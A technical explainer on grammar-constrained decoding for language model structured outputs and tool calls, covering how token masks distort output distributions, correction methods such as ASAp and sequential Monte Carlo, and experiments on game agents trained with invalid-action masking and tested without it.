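# Grammar-constrained decoding during reinforcement learning for structured outputs and tool calls

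## Background: format constraints and reinforcement learning

Grammar-constrained decoding ensures that a language model's output always follows a required format, such as JSON or the call syntax of a software tool. Engineers also call it "structured" or "guided" decoding. At each step, a program blocks every token that could not lead to a valid output, and the model's next token is chosen from the rest. Developers use this method when a model's output feeds directly into other software, since a single missing bracket can make that software fail. According to the documentation of Guidance, a constrained-decoding library that Microsoft released in 2023, language models typically produce valid syntax but occasionally fail.

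Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and updating its parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A developer can leave the format constraint on during this training, so that every finished output has the right format even if the model would not have produced it alone. Once the constraint is removed, the model may produce the format unaided, or it may do no better than before training, or even worse.

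### How a model generates text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens generated so far, $y_{<t}$, the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

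A sampler draws one token from the model's next-token distribution and appends it to the text, and the model runs again. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Training uses the logarithm of this product, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

Sampling from a language model does not guarantee that the output follows a given format. Asking for JSON in the prompt and showing an example makes valid output more likely, but malformed continuations still have some probability of being sampled. This is an argument against relying on prompts alone in a post on the blog of vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models.

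### What a format requires

Suppose that a user asks about the weather in San Francisco and the model has access to a tool named `get_weather`. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, use a call to this tool as an illustration. The model generates some ordinary text, then a tag containing the tool's name, then the arguments:

```
{"city":"San Francisco"}
```

The arguments are in JSON, a text notation for data. JSON fixes the punctuation: braces around an object, double quotation marks around each field name and each string, a colon between name and value. It places no limits on which fields appear. That is the job of a JSON Schema, a separate document that lists the fields, their types and which of them are compulsory. A tool schema puts a JSON Schema for the arguments together with the tool's name and a description of its purpose. Lambert prints one for a tool of this name, and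 with its field renamed to match the call above it reads:

```
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Get current weather for a location",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"city": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["city"]
  }
}
```

The model usually receives this text in its prompt. A blocking program needs something more mechanical, a formal grammar, which is a set of rules for building every permitted string and no other. A small grammar for the arguments could be:

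```
root   ::= "{" "\"city\"" ":" string "}"
string ::= "\"" character* "\""
```

The first rule defines an output as an opening brace, the field name, a colon, a string and a closing brace. The second defines a string as any number of characters between quotation marks, where `character` is anything except a quotation mark, a backslash or a control character. A developer wrote this grammar to enforce the schema, but it is narrower than the schema. JSON permits a space after the colon and the grammar does not, so an output can satisfy the schema without matching the grammar.

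Full JSON needs a context-free grammar, in which rules can refer to themselves, because objects can contain other objects to any depth. A finite-state machine has only a fixed number of states, so matching unlimited nesting requires a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack that records which brackets are still open. vLLM's *Structured Outputs* covers options ranging from lists of permitted answers, through regular expressions and JSON Schemas, to context-free grammars, with a small version of the database language SQL as the example grammar.

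Tool calls add a complication because the tool's name determines which schema applies to the arguments. Li and colleagues' engine therefore leaves text unconstrained until a registered tag appears. After the tag for `get_weather`, for example, the engine applies the grammar for that tool's arguments, then lifts the constraint when the arguments are complete. In a long answer with one tool call, the constraint may apply to only a few tokens.

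"Valid" can mean several things here, and the differences matter for reading any result about formats:

| Output | Parses as JSON | Fits the schema | Correct content |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"city":"San Francisco"` | no | no | no |
| `{"city":94103}` | yes | no | no |
| `{"city":"San Diego"}` | yes | yes | no |
| `{"city":"San Francisco"}` | yes | yes | yes |

The output in the top row is invalid JSON because it lacks a closing brace. The one below it is valid JSON but has a number where the schema requires a string. The San Diego output is valid JSON and matches the schema, but it returns the weather for the wrong city. Constrained decoding can enforce valid syntax and, if the grammar encodes the schema, conformity to the schema. Whether the content is correct still depends on the model.

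### Constrained decoding step by step

Grammar-constrained decoding relies on a mask, a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) defines the entry $m_v$ as 1 if the text so far, followed by token $v$, can be completed into a string that satisfies the grammar, and 0 otherwise. A token that breaks no rule by itself can therefore still get a 0, because no valid ending exists after it.

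*Constrained Decoding*, part of the documentation for the widely used engine XGrammar, describes the cycle. A matcher tracks the current position in the grammar and uses it to compute the mask. The engine then sets the logit of every blocked token to minus infinity, so softmax gives those tokens a probability of exactly zero and distributes the full probability over the others. The sampler draws one of the remaining tokens, the matcher accepts it and advances, and the cycle repeats.

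Take the moment when the output so far is `{"city":` and the grammar demands a string. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four tokens share all the probability: a lone quotation mark has 0.60, a quotation mark joined to "San" has 0.10, "San" without a quotation mark has 0.20, and `null` has 0.10. The grammar allows the two tokens that begin with a quotation mark. The share of the model's unmasked probability on allowed tokens, here 0.70, is the valid mass. Writing it as $Z$, the masked distribution $q$ is

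$$q(v) = \frac{m_v\, p(v)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_u m_u\, p(u)$$

The probability of the lone quotation mark rises from 0.60 to about 0.86 and that of the joined token from 0.10 to about 0.14, which keeps their ratio at six to one.

The main engineering difficulty is that a model's tokens do not always match the units a parser uses, such as a whole string or a brace. A token can cover part of a unit or run across several, like the token here that contains both a quotation mark and part of a city name. Park and colleagues describe methods that precompute how tokens correspond to parser units, which takes tens of minutes for common grammars, and offer a faster method. Implementations also contain mistakes, and Park and colleagues report some that block tokens the grammar allows.

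The mask restricts some steps far more than others. Almost any token is allowed inside the city name, while the grammar allows only one string for the field name. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) measures this freedom by summing $\log_2$ of the number of allowed tokens at each step, so a fixed string scores zero. Because the measure ignores the model's probabilities, a step with a single allowed token scores the same whether the model would have produced that token anyway or had given it almost no probability. Only the valid mass distinguishes these cases.

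When the model already puts nearly all its probability on tokens the grammar allows, the mask changes little, which is why XGrammar's documentation claims minimal harm to generation. The same page recommends also describing the format in the prompt, because the mask acts only during sampling and the model's own distribution should match the format as closely as possible. When the model puts little probability on valid tokens, the mask determines much of the output, and rescaling the probabilities one token at a time can distort the relative probabilities of whole valid outputs.

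Small shortfalls in valid mass compound once the mask is removed. If the valid mass were 0.99 at each of 20 steps, about 82 percent of unmasked outputs would get through all 20 without an error. This percentage is the unaided validity, the share of outputs that satisfy the format when the model samples without a mask. With an exact mask, every completed output is valid regardless of the model's quality, but a length limit can cut off an output before its last brace.

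### Reinforcement learning on sampled outputs

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model samples one or more outputs for each prompt. These samples are rollouts. A reward function gives each rollout a number, which may come from a second model trained on human preferences or from a program that checks the answer. Such a program can also pay a format reward for output that parses, without blocking any token. The training then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction of the policy gradient ("policy", written $\pi_\theta$, is the field's word for the model as a distribution over outputs):

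$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[A(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in rollout $y$, and $A(y)$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the rollout scored than a baseline. The update raises the probability of the rollout's tokens when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. Subtracting a typical reward as the baseline makes updates less noisy, and it leaves their average direction unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the rollout being scored.

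Older methods train an additional model to predict the baseline. Two common methods take it from the other rollouts for the same prompt. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) to language models, treating the whole output as a single action. With $k$ rollouts and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$, its advantage is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

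Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_k)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_k)}$$

Suppose the model answers the weather question four times without a mask. Two calls are correct and receive a reward of 1. One names the wrong city, San Diego, and another lacks its closing brace, so both receive 0. Under RLOO, each correct call has an advantage of 2/3 and each failure has −2/3. Under GRPO, the advantages are 1 and −1. Lambert shows that without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantage equals RLOO's up to a constant factor. If all four calls had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

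GRPO also limits the size of each update. For each token, it divides the probability under the current model by the probability under the slightly older version that generated the rollout, and it stops rewarding changes that move this ratio outside a set range around 1. The technique comes from an earlier algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

Another safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty measures drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference between the log-probabilities that the current model and the reference assign to the current model's own outputs. Ahmadian and colleagues subtract the penalty from the reward, while *DeepSeekMath* puts it directly into the loss. The training of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) periodically replaced the reference with the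 latest version of the model, and Lambert notes that many recent projects on reasoning switch the penalty off. The penalty keeps the format of the trained model's tool calls close to that of the reference model's, whether those are clean or sloppy.

### Where the mask enters training

Sampling and updating are separate computations, often run in separate programs. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools, uses a typical setup in which vLLM generates the rollouts and a second, trainable copy of the model computes the update. Lambert explains that even with identical parameters, the two programs can assign somewhat different probabilities to the same token because their numerical routines differ, and that developers correct for this difference by reweighting.

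A mask in only one of the two programs opens a much larger gap. In fully masked training, the mask applies both to the sampling and to the probabilities in the update. In sampling-only masking, the sampler draws from $q$ while the update uses the unmasked $p$. For any allowed token the two are related by

$$\log q(v) = \log p(v) - \log Z$$

so the ratio of $p$ to $q$ is exactly the valid mass, 0.70 in the example of the quotation mark. The choice has consequences for what the model can learn. Where the grammar allows a single token, $q$ equals 1 whatever the parameters are, and the policy gradient in fully masked training is zero at that step. The model could give the required brace a probability of 0.9 or 0.001 and the update would be the same.

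Sampling-only masking does affect $p$, but the advantage determines the direction. The call for San Diego has a negative advantage, so the update lowers the probability of its closing brace along with that of the wrong city. If all four rollouts share an opening brace, the updates to its probability cancel out in the plain form of the update, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. The rollout with the missing brace can no longer occur among completed outputs, so a format reward would be the same for all of them and would drop out of the advantage. The model may still learn the format, because its parameters are shared across all tokens and a change at one step can alter the probabilities at another, but a perfect record of valid rollouts is not evidence that it has.

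(Training code also contains a different kind of mask, which excludes certain tokens from the loss, for instance the text that a tool returns. It blocks nothing during generation.)

### Mask on or off, in training and in use

A developer can apply the mask only during training, only when the finished model is in use, at both stages, or at neither.

| | Mask on in use | Mask off in use |
|---|---|---|
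| **Mask off in training** | The model learns from its own format errors, and the mask catches those that remain | The model learns from its own format errors and has to avoid them unaided |
| **Mask on in training** | The model works under the same constraint throughout | The model has to produce unaided a format that the mask supplied during training |

The bottom right cell, with the constraint on in training and off in use, raises the central question of whether a model trained under a grammar constraint produces valid formats without it. This cannot be determined from the bottom left cell, because the mask would hide any failure. The test is to measure how often the model's output is valid without the mask after training, and compare that rate with the same rate before training and, ideally, with that of a model trained the same way without the mask.

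Lambert describes constrained decoding and "strict mode" options as common in production systems. He adds that some providers of closed models also train specifically for reliable JSON, whereas users of open models get the constraint as a setting in engines like vLLM. That setting can be missing or fail to take effect. For example, vLLM's documentation warns that with Qwen3 Coder, a family of open models for programming, the constraint may switch off when reasoning is enabled if the server does not separate the reasoning from the answer. The model must then produce valid output unaided, unless the operator sets an additional flag to keep the constraint on.

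## How token-by-token masking changes what a model says

A mask guarantees the format of an output, but it also changes how often each valid output appears. Suppose a grammar requires dates in the form 2026-10-12, but the model tends to write "12 October 2026". The mask allows the token "12" because a year can begin with those digits. It then blocks the space that the model would most likely produce next, so the sampler has to take another digit. The result is a well-formed but wrong date, with a year in the 1200s. If the sampler had started with "20", the model could have completed the right date.

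### The masked and conditional distributions

Masked sampling rescales the probabilities at every step. A whole valid output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, including the token that ends it, therefore has the probability

$$q(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{Z_t}$$

where $Z_t$ is the valid mass at step $t$. The conditional distribution rescales only once. It takes the probabilities that the model assigns to complete outputs, drops the invalid ones and divides the rest by their sum. With $L$ for the set of valid outputs, and for any $y$ in $L$,

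$$p(y \mid x, L) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in L} p(y' \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the model's unaided validity, the probability that an output sampled without a mask is valid. Rejection sampling produces exactly this distribution by sampling without a mask and discarding invalid outputs. The average number of attempts per valid output is 1 divided by the unaided validity, so a model that gets the format right once in a thousand tries needs a thousand attempts on average.

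To sample from the conditional distribution one token at a time, a program would need one more number for each candidate token $v$: the probability $\Phi(v)$ that the model, continuing freely after $v$, ends with a valid output. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, call this number the future validity. The exact next-token rule is

$$p(v \mid x, y_{<t}, L) = \frac{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \Phi(v)}{\sum_u p(u \mid x, y_{<t})\, \Phi(u)}$$

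A mask replaces the future validity $\Phi(v)$ with 1 if any valid ending exists, however improbable, and with 0 otherwise. Masking and weighting by $\Phi(v)$ give the same token probabilities at a step only if every allowed token has the same future validity.

Take a first token that is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1, where the grammar allows both. A free continuation is valid with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. The mask blocks nothing at this step, so masked sampling picks A 90 percent of the time. Under the conditional distribution the probability of A is

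$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.009}{0.099} \approx 0.09$$

Counting outputs gives the same answer. Of 1,000 unmasked outputs, 900 begin with A and 100 begin with B. Only 9 of those beginning with A are valid, compared with 90 of those beginning with B, so A begins 9 of the 99 valid outputs. With masking, A still begins about 90% of outputs.

Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that masking can produce a different distribution from the model's own distribution conditioned on valid output. Their example is a format that permits only the strings "a" and "ba". The output begins with "b" 40 percent of the time under masking and about 6 percent of the time under the conditional distribution. They also prove that two grammars permitting the same strings always produce the same mask, so rewriting a grammar without changing the strings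 it permits can make the engine faster but cannot reduce the distortion.

### The correcting weight

The valid mass measures how far each masked output is from its proper probability. At each step, the unmasked probability of the sampled token divided by its masked probability is $Z_t$, and multiplying these ratios over the whole output gives

$$w(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} Z_t$$

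On valid outputs, the conditional distribution is proportional to $p$, and $p = qw$. Weighting each masked output by $w$, the product of its valid masses, therefore restores the right proportions.

In the example with A and B, the valid mass at the first step is 1 because the grammar allows both tokens. It drops at later steps, when the model puts probability on tokens that would break the format and the mask removes them. Masked outputs that begin with A have an average weight of 0.01, and those that begin with B have an average weight of 0.9. The average over all masked outputs is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099, which equals the unaided validity. This holds in general, because summing $q(y)\,w(y)$ over the valid outputs gives the total probability that the unmasked model assigns to them. A developer who logs the valid mass during masked sampling can therefore estimate unaided validity without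 sampling any unmasked outputs. The estimate is noisy when a few outputs account for most of the total weight.

Long outputs can have small weights even when the model nearly follows the grammar. Twenty steps with a valid mass of 0.95 multiply to about 0.36. One further step at 0.05 lowers the product to about 0.018. If that step were also at 0.95, the product would be about 0.34, nineteen times as large. Both outputs pass the same format check, so the difference shows only in the valid masses.

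### Grammar-aligned decoding

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect of masking with a deliberately awkward grammar, which permits only 00000 and the five-digit binary strings that start with 1. The prompt asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1. The model produced one about 90 percent of the time without the mask, but only 30 percent of the time with it. It gave 0 and 1 about equal probability as the first digit, and the mask allowed both, but after a 0 the only valid output is 00000, which does not end in 1.

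Their remedy is an algorithm named adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), which estimates future validity from earlier samples. It begins with an estimate of 1 for every beginning that the grammar permits, so its first output is an ordinary masked sample. It then works backwards through that output and recomputes the estimate for each beginning $s$:

$$\tilde\Phi(s) = \sum_v p(v \mid s)\, \tilde\Phi(s v)$$

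Blocked tokens contribute zero to this sum, and a branch that no sample has visited counts as if all its continuations were valid. Each new sample uses the latest estimates in the exact next-token rule and then updates them. The estimates never fall below the true future validity, and Park and colleagues prove that they converge to it as samples accumulate. In the binary example, a single sample of 00000 lowers the estimate for a first digit of 0 from 1 to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and later samples almost always begin with 1.

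In a harder test, Park and colleagues gave Mistral-7B 15 problems that ask for a string-manipulating program, 15 that ask for a formula over four-bit numbers, and 6 sentences to parse. They drew 2,000 samples per problem with each method, compared the expectations with those of the target distribution, and summed the squared differences. The sum was 2.259 with masking and 1.242 with ASAp for the string problems, and 1.852 and 0.802 for the four-bit problems. For parsing, masking had the lower sum, 0.109 against 0.159 for ASAp, though six sentences are too few to conclude much.

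Getting closer to the conditional distribution did not reliably produce more correct answers. On one string problem, ASAp returned a correct program in 1,588 of its 2,000 samples and masking in only 12. On another, ASAp was correct 69 times and masking 363 times. Both methods were still far from the conditional distribution on that second problem, and masking happened to favour the most likely output. Overall, ASAp gave correct answers more often than masking on the four-bit problems but less often on the string problems. The conditional distribution keeps the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs, so matching it helps only if the model gives correct outputs a higher probability than incorrect ones.

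In an appendix, Park and colleagues report fine-tuning Mistral-7B on examples of the required output, to make grammatical text more likely from the start, and repeating the comparison on held-out problems. The summed error on two four-bit problems was 0.677 with masking and 0.051 with ASAp. On four sentences, it was 0.278 with masking and 0.201 with ASAp. Masking still distorted the fine-tuned model's distribution, so training on the format did not make the correction unnecessary, at least on these six problems. The training used supervised examples, not reinforcement learning. Because every sample came from a constrained sampler, the experiment did not measure how often the model produces valid output without constraints.

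ASAp is slow, and on some problems it had barely improved after 2,000 samples. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that this is because the algorithm has to encounter an error before it can exclude it. ASAp works well if a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, but the number of possible errors grows exponentially with length, and when there are many, it performs much like rejection sampling. In tests reported in *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), ASAp took about 19 seconds per valid sample on a small database grammar, compared with 1.7 to 4.0 seconds for masking and for several learned corrections. On a full SQL grammar, it needed about 84 minutes for one sample, and its stored record grew by 7 to 8 mebibytes per token. The learned correction that the paper proposes, a small model trained once in advance, took 3 to 4 seconds on the same grammar.

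### Weighting several outputs at once

A program that can draw several masked outputs for a prompt can use the correcting weights directly. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, start from importance sampling, which draws a batch of masked outputs, computes each one's weight and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. In the example above, a typical batch of ten has nine outputs that begin with A, with an average weight of 0.01, and one that begins with B, with a weight of 0.9. The A outputs' weights add up to 0.09 out of a total of 0.99, so the program picks one of them about 9 percent of the time, as the conditional distribution requires. The weights add almost no computation, because the sampler already computes the valid mass at each step.

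This method wastes computation because the program finishes all ten outputs before it discards the nine poor ones. If the batch contains no B, the program can only return an A. Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights during generation. It keeps a set of partial outputs, known as particles, and multiplies each particle's weight by its valid mass at every step. When the weights become uneven, it resamples, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low ones. A particle that began with A survives until the model puts most of its probability on tokens that break the format. The particle's weight then drops sharply, and the next resampling will probably replace it with a copy of a particle that began with B.

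Loula and colleagues tested the method on Python code for data science, SQL queries, goal inference and molecule design. Small open models using it outperformed models more than eight times their size. It also beat methods that apply constraints only at the end, with a fifth to a tenth as many particles. Some of these gains came from checks that no token mask can express, such as executing partial code on a test case, rather than from correcting the mask. But experiments that removed one component at a time showed that the weight correction also improved accuracy by itself, and the best methods had output distributions closer to the target.

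The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of particles, since the model has to extend every one of them at each step. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) compares it to the computation needed for beam search, an older method that also extends several candidate outputs in parallel. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly revises a sample to bring it closer to the conditional distribution, so the computation grows with the number of revisions.

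### Better guesses about the next token

Fewer particles suffice if each starts from a better choice of token. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, improve the choice in two ways. One is a budget-aware mask, which blocks any token that has no valid ending within the length limit. An ordinary mask allows an opening brace even when too few tokens remain to close it. On 1,000 function-calling tasks with a limit of 128 tokens, sequential Monte Carlo with four particles produced valid JSON calls 95.3 percent of the time with ordinary masks and 100 percent of the time with budget-aware masks.

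The other improvement estimates how probable a valid ending is. Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler sequence model, to imitate the language model. They then combine it with a finite-state machine for the format to compute the exact probability of a valid ending under the simpler model. The sampler uses this probability to adjust the language model's probabilities, and the particle weights compensate for any errors in the imitation.

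On 500 questions that the model had to translate into SQL, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct achieved the following accuracy, in percent of queries that returned the right result:

| Source of the next token | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 59.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Budget-aware mask | 59.0 | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| Mask with hidden Markov model | 56.2 | 67.9 | 69.1 |

A single particle with an ordinary mask is plain masked decoding. Moving from one to eight particles added 7.4 points with no change to the model or the grammar, and the better masks added about 2 more. Some of the 7.4 points may come from dropping queries that ran out of tokens, but the rise suggests that plain masking had produced worse queries than those more likely under the model's own distribution. With one particle, the hidden Markov model lowered accuracy because no other particles could correct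 its errors.

Dang and colleagues also timed the methods on a single GPU. The ordinary mask took 1.08 times as long per token as unconstrained generation, and the budget-aware mask took 1.10 times as long. Using the hidden Markov model took 3.1 to 10.2 times as long, depending on the model's size. It also took about 2 GPU-hours to generate training text for that model and up to 3 more to train it. The method also needs a finite-state version of the format, which for SQL had about 32,000 states even in the compact form that the method permits.

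### Estimating future validity directly

Nie and colleagues studied masks combined with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together in a way that preserves its own distribution exactly. If a mask has already been applied to the large model's probabilities, this check preserves the masked distribution, so speculative decoding leaves the distortion from masking unchanged. Nie and colleagues confirmed this in 33 combinations of model and format. The samples were always within 0.007 of the masked distribution in total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outputs in common.

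They then replaced the mask's constant 1 with estimates of future validity. The test format was strings of balanced brackets, at most 16 characters long and three levels deep, generated by a toy language model small enough for exact calculation:

| Estimate of future validity | Distance from the conditional distribution | Extra model runs per position |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary mask) | 0.418 | 0 |
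| Valid mass one step ahead, from probabilities already computed | 0.359 | 0 |
| Valid mass one step ahead, computed afresh for each candidate | 0.290 | 1.4 |
| Eight trial continuations per candidate | 0.018 | 86.4 |
| Exact calculation | 0.014 | 0, after preparation |

The remaining 0.014 is sampling noise. Ordinary masking produced strings averaging 5.85 characters, compared with 2.77 under the conditional distribution, because the toy model tended to open brackets and the mask then forced it to close them.

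The low-compute estimate, which looks one step ahead, widened the gap on three of four small JSON schemas, in one case from 0.843 to 0.880, because a single token could change which endings remained possible. Exact calculation is practical for formats with few valid outputs or a small set of states. For general context-free grammars, Nie and colleagues prove that exact calculation is at least as hard as counting all valid strings of a given length, a problem with no known efficient solution.

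They also tested Qwen3-8B, a language model in practical use. For JSON formats with between 3 and 24 valid strings, masking moved its output distribution 0.17 to 0.68 away from the conditional distribution, and exact calculation removed that distance. The largest distance, 0.996 on balanced brackets, needs careful interpretation because Qwen3-8B almost never wrote valid bracket strings unaided. Nearly all the probability it gave to valid outputs was on stopping immediately, so the conditional distribution was almost entirely the empty string, which few developers would want. When a model so rarely produces valid output unaided, the conditional distribution can be a poor goal.

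Masking can cause a large distortion even without nesting. One calculation used strings of 30 binary digits with at most 15 ones. The base model produced ones 70 percent of the time, so it reached the limit early and the mask forced zeros for the rest of the string. The resulting distribution was at a distance of 0.909 from the conditional distribution. The exact rule lowers the probability of a one at the first digit from 0.70 to 0.48. A schema that caps the length of a list or text field imposes the same kind of limit.

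In a trial with six JSON schemas and a working speculative decoder, Nie and colleagues measured 87.1 tokens per second with ordinary masks. Computing future validity afresh for the four most likely candidates reduced the speed to 60.9, while reusing existing probabilities reduced it to 84.7. They measured speed and whether the outputs parsed, but not how close the samples came to the conditional distribution, so it is still unknown how much an accurate correction would slow decoding on realistic schemas.

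All these corrections change the sampler but not the model's parameters, so without the mask, the model produces valid output just as often as before. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead applies reinforcement learning to grammar-constrained decoding.

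## Game agents trained with illegal moves masked, then tested without the mask

The most direct evidence on what an agent learns under a mask comes from computer games. A game-playing agent usually picks each move from one fixed list that covers every situation, and most moves on the list are illegal at any given moment. In Dota 2, a battle game, the list has 1,837,080 entries, and buying an item, for example, is legal only when the player has enough gold. Invalid action masking overwrites the logits of illegal moves before each move, just as constrained decoding does for invalid tokens. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained agents this way and then measured how well they played without the mask.

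### The harvesting experiment

The test game was µRTS, a small real-time strategy game on a grid. The agent owned a base and a worker and had to collect resources quickly. It earned 1 point when a worker harvested a resource and another when the worker brought it back to the base. Each game lasted at most 200 steps, with one move per step.

A move consists of eight choices: the square of the unit that should act, the type of action (for example moving, harvesting or attacking), several directions, the kind of unit to produce and the square of a unit to attack. The agent samples each choice independently from its own set of logits, so the log-probability of a move is the sum of eight log-probabilities. Choosing the acting unit is hard at first, because usually only the base and the worker can act. A random choice finds one of them with probability 2/16, or 12.5 percent, on a 4 × 4 map, but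 only 2/576, or about 0.3 percent, on a 24 × 24 map.

Huang and Ontañón trained agents with PPO for 500,000 steps on four map sizes, with four random seeds per setting. Some agents trained without a mask and received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid move. Others trained with full masking, which applies the mask during both sampling and the update. A third group used the mask only during sampling, which the paper calls naive masking. The last group trained with full masking and then played without a mask.

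The mask covered only two of the eight choices, the acting unit and the attack target. An agent could still pick an impossible direction with the mask on, and had to learn those rules from experience. In a follow-up on the full game, *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) found that masking only the type of action had little effect, while masking its details as well improved play considerably. They made both comparisons with the mask on.

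### Returns and invalid moves

The return is the total reward in one game. These are averages over the last ten games and the four seeds:

| Training and test | 4 × 4 | 10 × 10 | 16 × 16 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, no penalty | 30.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| No mask, penalty 0.01 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| No mask, penalty 0.1 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| No mask, penalty 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
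| Fully masked training, mask on in test | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Sampling-only masking, mask on in test | 59.6 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| Fully masked training, mask off in test | 33.5 | 25.9 | 17.3 | 17.4 |

When the mask was removed, the agents' return fell by 16 percent on the smallest map and 57 percent on the largest. On the three larger maps, their return was still far higher than that of any agent trained without a mask, but on the smallest map, the agents with a penalty of 0.01 did better.

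Huang and Ontañón also counted the moves per game that named an invalid acting unit. In each cell below, the number before the plus sign counts choices of a square with no valid unit, and the number after it counts choices of a unit that did not belong to the agent:

| Training and test | 4 × 4 | 10 × 10 | 16 × 16 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, no penalty | 2.2 + 2.7 | 90.1 + 103.0 | 184.7 + 2.5 | 197.7 + 0.9 |
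| No mask, penalty 0.01 | 0.0 + 0.0 | 0.0 + 0.0 | 0.0 + 0.0 | 0.0 + 0.0 |
| Fully masked training, mask off in test | 63.6 + 17.6 | 128.8 + 7.8 | 165.1 + 0.5 | 150.1 + 0.9 |

Assuming every game ran for the full 200 steps, the agents trained with the mask picked a valid unit about 59 percent of the time on the smallest map and about 25 percent on the largest. Choosing at random would succeed 12.5 and 0.3 percent of the time, respectively. Training with the mask therefore taught the agents something about which units can act, but not enough to play reliably without it.

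The agents also took much longer to learn to play without the mask. With the mask on, their average return reached 40 after 9 percent of training on the smallest map and 11 percent on the 10 × 10 map. With the mask off, it took 76 and 94 percent, and on the two larger maps the average never reached 40. A developer who watched only the masked returns could have stopped training long before the agents were able to play without the mask.

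By contrast, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 or 0.1 almost never named an invalid unit, but they earned almost no reward on the larger maps. An agent can avoid this kind of penalty by naming its own base at every step and never harvesting anything. With a penalty of 1, the agents on the largest map still made 49.7 invalid choices per game on average, though a single failed run out of four could account for that average. The penalty needs careful tuning, and none of the four values worked on large maps. Language-model developers can similarly use format rewards, but their models start training with far more knowledge of the format.

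Agents trained with sampling-only masking earned the highest return in the experiment. On the smallest map, they learned to cross to the other side and harvest more resources there. On the largest map, however, they needed 49 percent of training to reach a return of 40, compared with 18 percent under full masking. The KL divergence between the policies before and after an update was also far higher than in any other setting, and Huang and Ontañón warn that such abrupt changes could hurt performance on harder tasks. They did not test the sampling-only agents with the mask off, so the experiment does not show which kind of masked training produces better play without the mask.

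### Why blocked moves get no direct gradient

Suppose an agent chooses among four moves, $a_0$ to $a_3$, and all four logits equal 1, so each move has a probability of 0.25. The agent samples $a_0$ and receives a reward of 1. For a softmax policy $\pi$, the derivative of the sampled move's log-probability with respect to the logit $z_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a_0)}{\partial z_j} = \mathbf{1}[j = 0] - \pi(a_j)$$

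where $\mathbf{1}[j=0]$ is 1 for the sampled move and 0 for the others. Huang and Ontañón use this example to compare the gradients. Without a mask, the gradient is

$$[\,0.75,\ -0.25,\ -0.25,\ -0.25\,]$$

If $a_2$ is illegal and the mask blocks it, the other three moves have a probability of one third each, and the gradient becomes

$$[\,0.67,\ -0.33,\ 0,\ -0.33\,]$$

The masked probabilities do not depend on the logit of $a_2$, so its gradient is zero. Huang and Ontañón prove that the resulting gradient is a correct policy gradient for the masked policy, because in any given situation the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The gradient points towards better play with the mask on, but it carries no information about whether the agent would choose $a_2$ with the mask off.

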